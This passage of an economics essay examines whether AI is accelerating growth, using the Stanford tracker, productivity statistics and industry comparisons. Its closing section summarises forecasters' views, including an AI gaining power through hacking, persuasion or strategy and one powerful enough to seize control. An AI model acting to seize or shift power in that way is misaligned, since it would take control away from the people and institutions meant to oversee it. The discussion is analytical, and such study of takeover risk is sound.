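The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates this approach with twelve indicators called the Transformation Tracker. The lab keeps three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, the capital share and the share of information capital. It leaves out the elasticity of substitution because economists can't estimate it consistently and quickly enough, and unmeasured productivity because nobody publishes a regular series for it.

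The lab drops the capital-to-output ratio for a different reason, because a takeoff could push it either way. Firms might build many machines before output rises much, which would raise the ratio, and later each machine might produce more and more, which would lower it. In the extreme scenario the ratio rises by 18 percent, since capital grows by 56.3 percent and output by 32.4 percent. In an economy where machines build ever better machines, it would eventually fall. The lab is right that the ratio can't be interpreted without knowing the stage of the takeoff, but a sharp rise in the early years would still be informative.

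The other indicators cover output growth, real interest rates, energy use and the network-adjusted capital share, which is the share of spending on a product that goes to owners of capital anywhere along its supply chain. If this share reached 100 percent in electronics, machines would be making electronics and all their inputs without any paid labour. That makes it the closest thing in the tracker to a direct test of the theory that machines will build machines. Interest rates matter because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer higher rates.

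To decide whether an indicator is unusual, the lab fits a straight-line trend to its history, usually from 1997 to 2019, and measures how far and for how long the indicator normally strays from that line. The lab then simulates thousands of possible paths after 2019, centred on the trend's value in 2010, and compares the latest one-year average with them. An average above the 95th percentile of the simulated values counts as strong evidence of transformation, one between the 80th and 95th as mild evidence, and one below the 20th as contradictory evidence. Anything else is neutral.

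| Rating on 1 July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild | Real interest rate; information equipment as a share of business equipment; software relative to research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, TFP and labour productivity; two network-adjusted capital shares; energy consumption |
| Contradictory | None |

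If nothing had changed since 2010, chance would produce on average 0.6 strong ratings, 1.8 mild ones and 2.4 contradictory ones. The actual ratings clearly lean more towards transformation. But the lab compares today's values with the 2010 level, not with a continuing trend, so any series that has kept rising at its old pace scores highly. The lab chose this method deliberately because it wants a lasting trend to count as evidence. Both strong ratings belong to series that, according to the lab's notes, are continuing a long upward trend, so they are weak evidence that AI has sped anything up.

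Other factors could also explain the rise in the capital share. Nordhaus noted that some economists attribute much of it to housing or measurement error, and sellers' market power would also raise the share. Output and productivity growth, which a takeoff should affect most directly, show no break. Both network-adjusted shares are flat, and the highest one in any industry is below its peak from earlier in the century. The lab concludes that there is no decisive evidence of transformation.

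### Productivity since 2022

US labour productivity has grown faster in the past few years. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in nonfarm business that quarter and 0.3 percent in manufacturing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives a nonfarm business rise of 2.1 percent over the year to that quarter, so the three earlier quarters must have averaged about 1.6 percent. Quarterly rates vary too much for any one of them to be good evidence of a trend.

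*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that US productivity grew 1.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown 2.4 percent a year since 2022. This is a clear increase, but it only returns growth to about its 1948 to 2007 average of 2.5 percent. CSIS considers the data too limited to show whether AI is responsible.

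TFP figures come out later and show less. Bontadini, Corrado and their co-authors found that TFP grew 0.9 percent a year from 2017 to 2024, far below the rates in the extreme scenario, and most of that period came before ChatGPT.

Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, judge that AI has had a small effect on aggregate productivity so far, and they think the productivity pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They still expect large and lasting effects eventually, because AI is spreading widely, setting off related inventions and improving quickly, which are the three features of a general-purpose technology.

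In the Institute's inputs for mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues assume that AI can affect 14 percent of human tasks, that people use it for a tenth of that work, and that it raises productivity there by 35 to 57 percent. Their formulas imply that AI had by then raised TFP by about 0.3 percent in total and output per worker by roughly 0.6 to 1.3 percent. The pickup in growth since 2022 adds up to almost 4 percent over three and a half years, so on these assumptions AI could explain between a sixth and a third of it, mostly through extra capital.

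Other economists give AI more credit. Imas first wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the gains seen in individual workplaces had not reached the national figures, but he changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the data. Brynjolfsson sees the revised figures as the start of returns on years of hidden investment. Daniel Rock, who worked out the J-curve with him, tells the blog geekway in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* that the AI in today's statistics is probably the machine learning of the 2010s, because generative AI is still too new to show up. Rock's view is compatible with the Federal Reserve economists' finding that the pickup came before ChatGPT, since earlier kinds of AI could have contributed to it.

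The sceptics also disagree with each other. Ilian Mihov's calculation of negative TFP growth for 2026 is hard to reconcile with the official figures. If output per hour rose by 2.1 percent while TFP fell, then more equipment and better-qualified workers must have contributed over 2.1 points, about twice as much as in 2017–2024. The data-centre boom is large, but in the invented example, tripling server spending added only 0.35 points in the best year.

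Jason Furman's description of American companies fits the figures better. He thinks perhaps 10 percent have found large gains from AI and most hardly use it. If firms that produce a tenth of output became 10 percent more productive over three years, they would add about 0.3 percentage points a year to national productivity growth, which is too little to detect in data this noisy.

Carl Frey's forecast that AI will do less for productivity than computers did also fits the data so far. If the Federal Reserve economists are right about the timing, AI caused little of the recent pickup in productivity growth, so the pickup is weak evidence about how AI will compare with computers.

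### Do industries that use more AI grow faster?

National figures combine AI's effects with everything else in an economy, so several economists have compared industries instead. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, sorted industries by the share of firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI in 2022. They compared growth in 2022 and 2023 with each industry's record since 1998. In the quarter of sectors that used AI most, TFP growth was 2.1 percentage points a year higher than the comparison with other industries would predict.

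This is the strongest result in favour of AI in official data, but it has weaknesses. TFP growth rose from 0.7 to 2.0 percent a year in the AI-intensive industries and fell from 0.5 to −0.4 percent in the others. About two fifths of the difference between these changes therefore comes from the decline in industries that use little AI, which AI can hardly have caused. The method also assumes that every other shock hit both groups equally, which is hard to justify for the two years after the pandemic.

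The result also depends on how AI-intensive industries are defined. When Highfill and Samuels used AI adoption in 2018 instead of 2022, the estimate fell to 0.9 points with a standard error of 1.0, so the true effect could easily be zero. The two lists differ in only one sector, with finance on the 2018 list and education on the 2022 list.

Timing and scale make it even harder to conclude that AI caused the faster growth. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so generative AI can't have affected the first of the two years. Only 5.2 percent of firms reported using AI in 2022, and the top quarter of sectors began at 7.1 percent. If AI users produced a fifth of a sector's output, their TFP would have had to grow more than 10 points a year faster than before to raise the sector's growth by 2.1 points. Highfill and Samuels call their results preliminary and did not separate firms that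 make AI from firms that use it.

Two other comparisons find the same weak pattern. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, found faster productivity growth in industries that adopted more AI. But adoption explained little of the change in each industry's contribution to national growth, and a few industries accounted for most of the gains. Syverson compared sectors by their 2025 adoption rates and found a positive but unclear relationship. None of these comparisons can rule out that the industries adopting AI early were already improving quickly.

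The history of computers suggests that AI's contribution to growth may take years to appear in the statistics. Highfill and Samuels recount that about 13 years passed between Solow's 1987 remark about computers and a consensus that they mattered. By then economists had found that producing information technology was the main source of TFP growth in the late 1990s. Part of the delay came from the way growth was measured. Government statisticians adopted new output indexes in 1996, began counting software as investment in 1999 and extended quality-adjusted prices to more equipment. If they have to make similar changes for AI, some of the growth of the mid-2020s may appear only in later revisions.

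### Is GDP the right yardstick?

Some people who worry about advanced AI think it would be a mistake to wait for a takeoff to appear in GDP, even if statisticians measured GDP perfectly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the scenario *AI 2027*, argued this in his 2020 post *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He cares about the point of no return, after which people can do little to change how AI turns out. It could come years before growth speeds up. An AI system that was very good at hacking, persuasion or strategy could shift power between governments, companies and machines without first building factories or raising output.

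He also separates the speed of AI progress from the speed of growth. AI could improve quickly while firms, regulators and building sites slow its effect on output, and GDP could accelerate sharply even if AI improved gradually. In either case, a forecaster who looked only at GDP would misjudge how much time people had to react.

Current evidence partly supports Kokotajlo. Carollo and colleagues report that AI models are improving steadily, and by some measures faster than before, and cite the recent apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The Stanford tracker's output and productivity readings stayed neutral. A proof has no market price, so statisticians would at most record what it cost to produce. A lab that kept its strongest models for its own research would also add little to measured output until something it invented reached customers.

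Economists reply that measures of ability have wrongly suggested a takeoff before. According to Nordhaus, the cost of a standard computation fell by 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014, yet economic growth didn't take off. Consumers can't eat electronic output, as he puts it, so progress in one activity has to be weighted by what people will pay for it. GDP applies those weights, so using it makes us less likely to mistake a technical advance for a change in the economy.

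Paul Christiano argues that takeoff will be slow because, before anyone builds an AI powerful enough to seize control, someone will probably have built a slightly weaker one that is still worth a great deal of money. Companies would compete to sell it, and growth would pick up before the dangerous system existed. This depends on firms putting new AI to use almost as fast as labs improve it, which Korinek and colleagues don't expect. In their substantial scenario, AI can do about half of all cognitive work by 2030, but people use it for only two fifths of that half, and TFP growth stays within the range of the computer boom until 2029. In that scenario, the early rise in growth that Christiano predicts would be too small to see in the accounts.

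Both sides may be right about different questions. GDP is the right measure for a forecast of incomes, and a takeoff that never showed up in GDP would not be an economic takeoff. For the danger Kokotajlo has in mind, more useful measures would be how much of the labs' own research AI does and how long a task it can finish alone, neither of which appears in the national accounts.
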